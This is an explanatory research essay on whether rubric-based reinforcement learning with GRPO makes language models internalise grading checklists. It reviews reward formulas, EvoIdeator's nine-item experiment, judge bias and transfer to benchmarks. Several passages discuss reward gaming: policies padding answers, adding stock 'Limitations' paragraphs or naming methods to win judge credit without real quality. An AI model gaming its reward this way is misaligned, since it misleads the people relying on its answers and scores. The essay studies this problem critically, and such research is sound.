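# Whether reinforcement learning makes a language model internalise its grading checklist

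## How a checklist becomes a reward, and what internalising it would mean

A large language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score an answer by comparing it with a known result or running a set of tests. Nobody can check advice about a sore neck that way, so for open-ended tasks like this many developers now use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. A second language model, called the judge, scores each answer against the rubric.

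*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the rubric to schools and universities. Students usually get to read the rubric before writing an essay, but a language model in rubric training usually answers the task and receives a score without seeing the rubric. Researchers often say they hope the model will "internalise" the criteria, so that it meets them unprompted on the first attempt. That word covers several different claims, which are hard to tell apart without knowing what the training does to the model.

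### From written principles to rubrics

Attempts to train written principles into a model's weights predate rubric training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmful content with about ten short principles. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the original requests and final rewrites, so that it would give the improved kind of answer straight away. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objected that such methods use the principles only to produce training labels, so the model never learns the principles themselves. OpenAI put its safety rules in the prompt, collected answers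 whose written reasoning cited them, deleted the rules from the prompt, and trained the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. It then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the rules.

Both methods apply one body of principles to every request. In 2025 researchers turned to criteria written for a single prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes 130,000 user instructions, each with its own machine-written checklist, and a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the same month Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores directly in reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions. By August 2026 Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, had listed nearly twenty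 such methods, some of them for software agents, images and audio.

### One training step

Take a single prompt. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to it; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. The judge reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or unmet. Write $m_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ is met and $m_k = 0$ if not, and let $w_k$ be its weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. The rubric reward is then

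$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and a bad answer can score below zero. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, scores answers this way, with criteria weighted from −10 to +10. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of HealthBench's rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for directly explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it fails to mention when worsening symptoms call for professional help, so the judge has to notice an omission to mark that criterion as met.

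Other papers handle negative criteria differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each fault the answer avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and weight them 0.9, against 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. If the weights and verdicts are the same, these reward functions differ for any one prompt only by an added constant and a scaling factor, and the next step of training removes both. HealthBench's published scoring, however, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out as pseudocode, clips every negative total to zero. A training reward that did the same would give a poor answer and a terrible one the same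 score when both totals are negative.

The next step is the update itself. Most rubric training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

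A positive advantage makes the answer more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable. Leaving aside some limits on the size of the step, answer $o_i$ pushes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat A_i\cdot\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is the answer's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives that token. The rubric affects the update only through the single number $\hat A_i$.

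### Four criteria, three answers

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates rubrics with the request "Can you introduce the idea of reinforcement learning?" and three criteria worth +3, +6 and −7. The table adds a fourth criterion and three answers, all invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds step by step, with a complete structure | +3 | met | met | unmet |
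| Explains agent, environment and reward | +6 | met | unmet | met |
| Confuses the roles of environment and reward | −7 | unmet | unmet | met |
| Names a task for which the method is a poor choice | +6 | unmet | unmet | unmet |
| Points | | 9 | 3 | −1 |
| Rubric reward (points divided by 15) | | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Advantage | | +1.30 | −0.16 | −1.14 |

The three rewards have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.27, which gives the advantages in the last row. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula would give rewards of 0.73, 0.45 and 0.27, but the same advantages.

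Answer C explains the agent correctly and then muddles two other roles, and GRPO applies −1.14 to every token in it, including the good sentences. Every token of answer A gets +1.30, including any filler. A single step therefore doesn't separate the words that earned the score from the rest. That separation happens only over thousands of prompts, as the effects of features that regularly accompany high scores accumulate and those of accidental features cancel out. But a feature can regularly accompany high scores without being what the criterion was meant to capture, and GRPO still reinforces it.

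The fourth criterion carries as much weight as any other positive one, but it has no effect because none of the three answers met it, so it could not distinguish between them. If all three had met it, every reward would have risen by 0.40 and the advantages would have stayed the same. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, complain that the single reward hides which important criteria the policy keeps missing, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, add that reweighting scores cannot introduce a behaviour absent from the sampled answers. The problem is common for rare behaviours. If the policy meets a criterion in one answer out of a hundred, a group of 16 will contain no such answer about 85% of the time. For scores that are simply right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of groups that provide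 no contrast as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a criterion's weight makes no difference when that criterion alone separates the answers in the group. An optional nicety then affects the policy as much as an essential fact would. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a variant that normalises each kind of reward separately, and motivates it by showing that, in a group of two answers, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages under GRPO as rewards of 0 and 2. What a policy learns from a rubric therefore depends heavily on which criteria its own answers differ on, and training can strengthen only those it already meets sometimes.

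In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer across many attempts more likely to be correct, but it did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was correct. The training seemed to make good answers more reliable without adding new ones. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in 2024, so the result may not hold generally. A policy may also pick up a behaviour on one prompt and carry it to another where it had never appeared, and GRPO can then reinforce it there. Rather than wait for this transfer, some researchers show the policy parts of the rubric for a while during training.

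In the ordinary set-up, though, the policy never sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, gave their policy only the prompt, and gave the criteria to the judge. Such a policy answers only from the prompt throughout training, so anything it learns has to show in its prompt-only answers. Training is directly designed to improve those answers, so it would be strange not to find some improvement.

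### A fixed list and a list for each prompt

How much of a rubric a policy could learn depends on whether the rubric stays the same. Gunjal and colleagues included one variant with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. Because every training step uses the same list, a policy could in principle learn all of it and afterwards write as if the list were in every prompt.

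Nothing similar is possible for a rubric written for one prompt. The requirement to explain agent, environment and reward is useless for any other question. A policy can memorise such requirements for prompts it is trained on repeatedly (Mahmoud and colleagues went through their training prompts five times), so evaluations need prompts that were not in training. On a new prompt, only patterns shared across rubrics can help. If many medical rubrics reward a sentence about when to see a doctor, the policy can learn to include one in its medical answers.

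Shan and Shao distinguish a constitution from a rubric in terms of probability. A constitution is a distribution $P(\mathcal R)$ over criteria, fixed before any prompt arrives, while a rubric for prompt $x$ is drawn from $P(\mathcal R\mid x)$. A policy that had learned everything it could from prompt-specific rubrics would behave as though it could infer the likely $\mathcal R$ from $x$. This is plausible for criteria about tone or structure, but a criterion that asks for a particular fact requires the policy to know that fact, which a score such as 0.4 does not provide.

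Huang and colleagues build their training method on such regularities. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into groups and matches the groups to a shared list of capabilities in the domain. Groups with no reliable match count only for their own question. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a rubric-scoring framework, offers some evidence about which regularities a policy picks up most easily. In its experiment, a model was trained on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria and tested on 81 others. The number of answers with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became a third shorter, so padding cannot explain the gain. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, and some about content and facts stayed unmet, as one would expect if habits carry over and facts do not. The experiment is small, however, and the reported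 result comes from the best of ten checkpoints as measured on those same 81 prompts, which biases it upward.

### Four claims that share a word

The least demanding claim is that rubric training makes the model write better first drafts on similar prompts. A test of this compares the model's single-pass answers before and after rubric training, on prompts of the same kind that were not in training, with nothing but the prompt shown. A higher score after training supports the claim but is little evidence of why the answers scored better. If the judge that scores the test also supplied the reward, the increase may reflect flaws that judge misses.

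Another test is whether the trained model behaves much the same with and without the rubric in its prompt. If it had absorbed the criteria, seeing them should change little. Researchers can compare the model's scores in the two conditions, or the probabilities it gives to the same text. Mahmoud and colleagues use the probabilities to define their "self-internalization gap". But either difference can also shrink because the model has become worse at following a rubric in its prompt.

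Transfer is the separate claim that the improvement extends to tasks and criteria outside the training set. Gunjal and colleagues report gains on multiple-choice science questions, where no rubric applies. A policy could pass the tests above but fail to transfer if it learned only what good answers to one type of question look like. Conversely, a policy might apply general habits of care to many tasks but still improve a good deal when shown its rubric.

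A further claim is that the answers are better and do not merely earn more credit. The opposite is surface compliance, where an answer has features that win credit from the judge but lacks the quality the criterion was written to capture. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for generating rubrics, with instructions to guard against stock templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length and superficial coverage of the required elements. The checklist researchers of 2025 found early on that their models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak judge's scores rose sharply, while a stronger panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

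Surface compliance can satisfy the other three claims. For example, a policy might learn to end every answer with a vague paragraph headed "Limitations", which the judge accepts. Its first drafts would score higher on new prompts, and the habit would transfer to every task whose rubric mentions limitations. Showing it the rubric would change nothing, because the paragraph would already be there. But readers would be no better off. A useful definition of internalisation therefore has to include quality. Internalisation is a lasting change in the weights that makes prompt-only answers meet the criteria because they have the qualities the criteria describe. Measurements of transfer, or of closeness to the model with the rubric in view, can then show how far such a change reaches, but they cannot establish that it has occurred.

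### Behaviour, representation and values

Even if a policy met all four claims, the model might not contain the checklist in any form. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of tokens, and very different internal arrangements can produce the same answers. The model might represent the criteria together and draw on them as it writes, or it might have acquired a dozen unconnected habits, such as one for opening an answer and another for citing evidence, which together happen to satisfy the list. Scores on answers cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Neither can asking the model to recite its criteria, because a capable model can guess what a grader would want without using that guess when it writes.

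Deliberative alignment, by contrast, trains the model on reasoning that cites the rules, so OpenAI has some grounds for saying that its model learns their content. Ordinary rubric training never gives the model being trained such text, so a claim that it represents the checklist would need evidence from inside the network. For example, researchers might show that altering one internal feature changes how the model handles one criterion across many unrelated prompts.

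Whether the model values what the checklist requires is a further question. A model disposed to be accurate and a model disposed to write whatever a judge would credit as accurate give different answers only where the judge is wrong or where being accurate would lose points on another criterion. Even if a model stayed accurate in those cases, that would show only that its habit is robust, since a person can keep to a house style for years, under pressure and without supervision, and have no opinion about it.

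## Research ideas: first drafts after training on a nine-item checklist

Internalisation is most likely when the checklist is fixed. In *EvoIdeator*, Sauter, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed checklist to train a small model to propose scientific research. After 100 training steps, the model's first drafts scored higher than before, and the researchers concluded that the reward "internalizes the checklist criteria as a general generation capability". They published scores for almost every item, along with their prompts, so readers can see which of those criteria improved and what the model had already been told to do.

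### Draft, judge, revise

The policy was a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, that reasons before it answers. To build the prompts, the researchers sampled 1,000 works published in 2025 from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. For each work, a language model wrote a research question that could have led to it and a short literature review based on the abstracts of up to 20 related papers. The policy received the question and the review, and had to propose one research idea under seven set headings.

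Five of the nine checklist items are "primary objectives":

- **Grounding:** the idea builds on established principles or the closest existing approaches, and identifies what they lack.
- **Feasibility:** the data, computing power and equipment are realistic, and the proposal states what it depends on.
- **Problem:** there is a specific research question or falsifiable hypothesis, with an explanation of why it matters.
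- **Risk:** the proposal names the ways it could fail and offers a remedy or a fallback.
- **Method:** the plan could refute the claim, and specifies data, metrics, existing methods to compare against, and at least one ablation (a rerun with one component removed) or sanity check.

The other four items are secondary. They cover layout, professional and specific writing, innovation, and length.

The training judge was a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, that is, trained on R1's outputs. It scored each checklist item separately as 1 or 0, so that polished writing could not make up for a weak plan, and was told to give a 0 when in doubt. For every 0, it also quoted a short passage from the proposal, explained what was wrong with it and suggested an edit. The policy then received its draft with these comments and wrote a revision, which the judge scored the same way.

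With one draft $y^{(0)}$ and one revision $y^{(1)}$, the return for attempt $j$ is the sum of two rewards, and its advantage is the distance from the average of the eight attempts at that prompt:

$$R_j=r\big(y_j^{(0)}\big)+r\big(y_j^{(1)}\big),\qquad A_j=R_j-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}R_i$$

This is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the draft, the revision or the reasoning before either. The first draft's tokens therefore get credit for a revision that the policy wrote later, with help. Training can reinforce a weak draft or suppress a good one, depending on how the revision went.

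Over many attempts, luck in the revisions averages out, leaving the draft's own reward plus whatever the draft contributes to a good revision. This training therefore rewards first drafts directly, and they could improve even if the policy learned nothing from the written comments. The run was also short, with five questions per step and 4,000 first drafts in all.

### A reward that falls as the proposal improves

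Sauter and colleagues describe their reward as lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words: the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Secondary items should likewise matter only between proposals that do equally well on the primary ones. If $P$ is the number of primary items met, out of five, and $S$ the number of secondary items met, out of four, the printed formula is

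$$r=\begin{cases}P & \text{if } P\ge 4\\ P+S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary items scores 7, while one that meets all nine items scores 5. If the policy improves the first proposal to meet a fourth primary item, the reward drops from 7 to 4, the same as for a proposal with good form and no scientific merit. The researchers stop counting secondary items at four primary items so that they don't dilute the signal once the primary ones are nearly complete. This works for comparing proposals above that threshold. But the eight attempts at a prompt can fall on both sides of it, and the formula then often reverses the intended order. A reward of $5P+S$ would have kept that order, since four secondary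 points could never outweigh one primary item.

The code behind the experiment may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, every item is worth one point, with no priority order, when a draft or revision meets fewer than four of the five primary items. By the published scores, first drafts meet an average of 1.08 primary items before training and 1.45 after it, so few can have reached four. Revisions by the trained model average 3.17, close enough to four for many to reach it and lose points.

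Those losses also affect the first draft, because the return adds the draft's score to the revision's. Suppose one attempt has a draft with two primary and two secondary items (4 points) and a revision with three of each (6 points), for a return of 10. Another attempt has a better draft, with two primary and three secondary items (5 points), and a better revision, with four primary and three secondary, but that revision earns only 4 points, so the return is 9. If these were the only two attempts, the better draft would get an advantage of −0.5 and the worse one +0.5.

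Sauter and colleagues attribute their model's weaker results on Innovation and Length to the priority order, and treat them as a sign that the reward worked as designed. The printed formula doesn't support this explanation for first drafts, because a point for Length counted as much as a point for Grounding in those drafts.

### What changed in the first draft

The researchers compared four set-ups on 96 prompts held out from training. One model had trained with the written comments and received them when revising. A second had trained on the reward alone and revised without comments. The other two set-ups used the untrained model, with and without comments. DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model than R1, was the reference judge.

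The two trained models wrote first drafts of almost the same quality, and both did better than the untrained model. The claim that they internalised the checklist rests on this advantage over the untrained model. During revision, the models with comments improved a good deal, while those without comments hardly improved.

The table gives the share of proposals that met each item. It leaves out Layout, as the researchers did, because nearly every proposal met that item. The second column summarises the instructions every model received before writing its first draft.

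| Item | Already requested in the prompt | Untrained draft | Trained draft | Untrained, revised with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Use the literature review; summarise prior work and the gap | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Feasibility | Stay feasible with current methods, data and computing | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Problem | State the problem, the gap and why it matters | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
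| Risk | Give one feasibility risk and one conceptual risk | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Method | Specify data, baselines, metrics and an ablation or robustness test | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Writing | Be specific; avoid vague buzzwords | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Innovation | Maximise novelty; separate what is new from prior work | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length | Nearly the same limits as the checklist | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
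| Sum | | 2.45 | 3.10 | 4.34 |

Training raised the first-draft score by 0.65, from 2.45 to 3.10 out of eight. The Writing item accounted for 0.21 of the gain and Grounding for 0.14, so more than half came from two items that the untrained model already met most of the time. Innovation, Feasibility and Method each added about 0.10. Risk added 0.02 and Problem 0.01, and Length fell slightly.

The 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate only for Grounding and Writing. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, and a direct comparison of the proportions puts Feasibility and Method at roughly the usual threshold for significance. However, that comparison does not correct for testing eight items at once, and the gains on Feasibility and Method are each nine or ten proposals out of 96.

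The overall improvement is probably not due to chance. The model trained without comments reached about the same level in a separate run. In another test, the trained model wrote first drafts four times, and the average scores, this time including Layout, fell between 3.97 and 4.09, a spread of 0.12 compared with the gain of 0.65. By this judge's standards, rubric training produced better first drafts on new prompts of the same kind, which is the weakest of the claims called internalisation.

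One round of comments raised the untrained model's score from 2.45 to 4.34. This gain of 1.89 is almost three times what training added to the first-draft score. The contrast is starkest for the Problem item. The untrained model met it in 5% of drafts and, after one round of comments, in 91% of revisions, so it could write a research question or hypothesis that satisfied the judge. After 100 training steps with Problem always on the checklist, the trained model still met it in only 6% of first drafts.

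Comments also helped the trained model nearly as much as the untrained one, adding 1.71 items against 1.89. Sauter and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it means that the benefits of training and feedback add up. But it fits poorly with their claim of internalisation. A model that had absorbed what the comments convey should need them less, yet the trained model's first drafts still lacked most of what the comments supplied. On the Problem item, comments added 0.88 for the trained model and 0.86 for the untrained one.

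One reason may be that the first drafts met some items too rarely, leaving the training few successes to reinforce. If a model meets an item in 5% of drafts, all eight drafts in a group will miss it in about two groups out of three. At 1%, the rate for Risk, this happens in more than nine groups out of ten. Scores for Grounding and Writing varied much more from draft to draft. These rates come from the reference judge, and the training judge may have been more lenient. A longer run might also have raised the rates of the rarer items once they began to appear. Even so, we would expect this pattern if the training mainly made the model more reliable at things it already did some of the time.

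### What the prompt already asked for

The policy never saw the checklist before drafting, but its prompt included much of the same content. The policy had to use the literature review, separate new contributions from prior work, name data, baselines and metrics, include "at least one ablation/robustness test", and give a feasibility risk and a conceptual risk. The prompt also listed the headings required by the Layout item, in order, which explains why nearly every proposal met that item.

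The untrained model received the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the difference between the two models. But training may simply have taught the model to follow these instructions more carefully, without making the criteria a lasting part of how it writes about research. Such a model would improve on this test but lose that gain if the prompt were just one plain sentence asking for a research idea.

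The item scores give this reading some support. Grounding and Writing improved most clearly, and both are close to explicit requests in the prompt. Problem and Risk barely moved, and each contains a requirement that the prompt leaves out. The prompt asks for a problem and a gap but not for a research question or hypothesis, and it asks for risks but not for ways to deal with them. Every other model in the comparison failed on the same two items. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model from Google with no training on this checklist, met Problem in 7% of its first drafts and Risk in none. Its drafts still met 3.50 of the eight items on average, compared with 3.10 for the trained model, largely because it kept to the length limits 81% of the time.

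Length is the exception. The prompt stated the length limits almost word for word, so a model that had only become better at following the prompt should have improved on this item. Perhaps the trained model exceeded the limits because it added detail to satisfy the other items. The gains on Feasibility and Method are also hard to classify, because the prompt only partly covers those items. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also tested both models with a bare request, or given the untrained model the full checklist before its first draft.

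Other rubric datasets have a similar problem, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They gave a language model each question with its rubric and asked which criteria could be inferred from the question alone. Across eight sets of questions and rubrics about research, science and medicine, the share of criteria that could be inferred ranged from about 4% to 34%. The lowest figures came from their own data, where they took the questions from a paper's goals and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments.

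On two of these low-leakage tests, GRPO with rubric rewards still improved the scores of a Qwen3-4B model's research plans, from 16.1 to 18.6 points for innovation and from 13.9 to 16.0 for experimental design. Rubric training can therefore raise scores on criteria that the question does not reveal, though here by only two or three points. The set-ups differ too much to compare these results directly with those from the nine-item checklist.

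### Knowing what to fix

Comments also have a large effect on tasks other than research ideas. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 language models 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and the models could revise their answers over five turns. The main score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 judged to meet every checklist item.

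Revision barely helped without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and several others got slightly worse. When the researchers told the models which items they had missed, most of the larger ones improved greatly, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at finding their own faults.

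A further test by Lee and colleagues helps to explain the gap. They showed two models the complete checklist when they revised, but did not tell them which items their answers had failed. After five turns Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B, which had made no progress by itself, went from 4.7% to 48.2%. In another variant, the models saw only half of the items, fixed those and made little progress on the rest. The models could often meet a criterion once they knew about it, but had difficulty working out what the criteria were. Some of the improvement may have come from hints in the checklists, because the researchers derived many of them from reference answers, and such items can give away part of the answer.

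This suggests that, for the policy to internalise the nine-item checklist, training would only need to teach it that a reader will look for a hypothesis, a fallback plan and so on. The policy can already do much of what the items require, and the list never changes. The scores for Problem show that training had not taught the policy to expect a reader to look for that item.

The result for the model trained without comments also hints that it may not have learned the checklist in a form it could use to inspect its own work. It revised its drafts throughout training and was rewarded for the revisions, but it still could not improve on its first attempt. The revision prompt could also explain this, because when there were no comments it told the model to make only "small, local improvements".

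Sauter and colleagues can reply that the model trained on the reward alone wrote first drafts as good as those of the model trained with comments. This supports part of their claim, because it shows that the reward was enough to improve first drafts and that the improvement did not depend on the prospect of later help. But it also means that the written comments added nothing measurable to first drafts, even though the researchers credit the combination of reward and comments with making the model internalise the criteria.

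Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found much the same on tasks ranging from logic puzzles to creative writing. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B either on single attempts or on the summed reward of an attempt and a revision written after feedback. On puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, first-attempt accuracy rose from 6% to 37% with single-turn training and to 35% with two-turn training. The two methods also had similar results on most other tasks, apart from one puzzle about grids of binary digits, where two-turn training reached 95% and single-turn training 13%. Song and colleagues concluded that putting feedback in the prompt for the revision is not enough to make a model internalise it. First attempts improved far more when they trained the model to produce its revised answers on the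 first attempt.

### Two judges from one developer

The researchers also reply that they scored the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, not the distilled R1 model that had supplied the reward. This is better than reusing the training judge, but both judges come from the same developer and may share some blind spots.

Research on related judges is divided. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from their relatives. The average bias was 8.9% when the relative was from the same series as the judge and 2.8% when it was from another series in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that candidates in every model family it tested got extra support from a judge of their own family. But *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared four judges on 41 answers and found a correlation of 0.86 between DeepSeek R1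 and V3.2, well within the range of 0.79 to 0.91 for all pairs. V3.2 also showed no sign of favouring DeepSeek's models. None of these papers tested the situation here, in which one judge's rewards train a policy from a different family and a related judge then scores it.

Sauter and colleagues tested the trained policy with comments from four models. On the nine-item scale, its revisions scored 5.64, 5.81 and 6.02 with comments from three DeepSeek models, and 5.13 with comments from Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the policy had become used to a DeepSeek "dialect" of feedback. But V3.2 appears to have scored all these revisions, since the scores for the original source of comments match the main results. When V3.2 also wrote the comments, the policy was correcting the same faults that V3.2 would then check for. If the other DeepSeek models interpret the checklist much as V3.2 does, their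 comments would give the policy a similar advantage, and the change of judge would be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

A more basic problem is that the judge's prompt contains the proposal and one checklist item, but neither the research question nor the literature review. The judge therefore could not check a proposal's account of earlier work against the review, or tell whether the idea answered the question. A confident paragraph about existing methods and their limits could pass the Grounding item even if it misrepresented the papers. The Writing item rewards "concrete named methods", which a policy can supply by naming more of them. The two clearest gains in the experiment were on these two items, where surface compliance would be easy. No published result shows that the trained model cheated in this way, but the scores could not have revealed it.

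### What human experts add

Sauter and colleagues used no human raters, which they list as a limitation. How much this matters depends on how well the judge agrees with experts. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 14 language models against expert votes on research proposals. The models' accuracy on overall quality ranged from 60% to 73%, and agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three models exceeded 60%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also found that automated judges, including DeepSeek R1, tracked experts' ratings of ideas only weakly.

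Stronger judges agree more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of three experts, compared with 0.43 for a much smaller Qwen model. The experts' average correlation with one another was slightly lower than Astra's, at 0.57. A judge as good as Astra could now rescore the 96 proposals, although soundness was difficult to score for every judge in that comparison and for the experts.

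The closest experiment with human raters is in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen3-30B, a larger relative of Qwen3-4B, to write research plans. Each research goal had its own ten criteria, taken from a published paper, and a frozen copy of the original model acted as the judge during training. For 100 goals, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training, with three experts assessing each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of ten, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. Because these experts had no part in the training, the improvement they saw in single-pass answers is stronger evidence of quality than any score in the nine-item experiment.

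The experts found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons, and clearer to carry out in 44%. The judges' scores during training suggest why. On cost and effort, the training judge's scores rose steadily, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, fell. After about 120 steps the two judges' overall scores also began to diverge, and later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. Their result shows that rubric training can produce both real gains and superficial compliance in the same model, which a single total score would hide.

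Goel and colleagues also tested their models on subjects outside the training data. Training on medical papers improved plans for machine-learning research by 15%, as scored by three stronger language models. This is some evidence of a general skill, though only within research planning. Sauter and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the first-draft gain is general, because all 96 test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts and used the same instructions and headings. Goel and colleagues suggest that training may have brought out an ability to plan research that their model already had, and that teaching it new skills may require methods that use the judge's written criticism as well as its score.

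## Documents and instructions: does rubric training carry over to tasks without the rubric?

Goel and colleagues tested transfer from medicine to machine learning, but the model still had to write research plans, which language models scored against rubrics. Transfer is stronger evidence when the test has no rubric. A model cannot pass a multiple-choice chemistry exam by reproducing the criteria for some other question, so a higher score suggests that the training changed something more general.

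Several groups report gains of this kind. Much of their evidence comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each.

### From technical documents to exam questions

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open instruction-following model from Meta. They started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, turned the documents into questions, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. Each criterion included the elements an answer must contain, keywords to expect and a scoring guide.

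The policy saw only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also had the rubric and the source passage, so it could check the science in an answer against the passage, which the judge in the nine-item experiment could not do. GPT-OSS-20B could award each criterion anything from zero to its full weight. GRPO compared 32 answers per question.

On held-out questions, the untrained model earned 26.1% of the available points and the trained model earned 71.7%. Another model, which learned from example answers to questions about the same documents, earned 41.8%, so practice with the subject matter probably explains only part of the gain. But GPT-OSS-20B provided both the training reward and these scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the trained model learned to exploit that judge.

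Four outside tests avoid this problem, because each question has a known answer. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of questions.

| Test | Content | Untrained | Trained | Gain (points) | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 84.53% | 85.44% | 0.91 | 12 of 1,319 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 50.06% | 52.88% | 2.82 | 141 of 5,000 |
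| GPQA Main | Graduate-level science | 25.22% | 33.93% | 8.71 | 39 of 448 |
| GPQA Diamond | A subset of GPQA Main | 24.24% | 32.32% | 8.08 | 16 of 198 |

The GSM8K gain could easily be due to chance. The gains on MATH and GPQA Main are too large to be explained by a lucky choice of questions, but they come from a single training run, and another run might give different results. The Diamond result adds little evidence because its questions are also in Main.

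Bhattarai and colleagues expect rubric training to transfer habits rather than facts. Their rubrics reward precise terms and step-by-step justification, which should help most on questions that resemble technical assessment, and scores did improve more on GPQA than on mathematics. But the untrained model scored about 25% on GPQA, which is what guessing would produce. It may have lacked almost all of the relevant scientific knowledge. It may instead have had more knowledge than its score suggests but often failed to end with a choice that the scoring script could read, in which case rubric training may have improved its score by teaching it to state a conclusion. Both models received the same prompt and scoring, but they may have differed in how reliably they followed the answer format. Comparing the share of readable answers before and after training would help to separate these explanations.

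In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including some that reported gains from random rewards, and found that most had understated the untrained model's score. They argue that better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful reading of the answers could have produced the same gains without training. Some trained models scored worse than the untrained model when it was tested properly.

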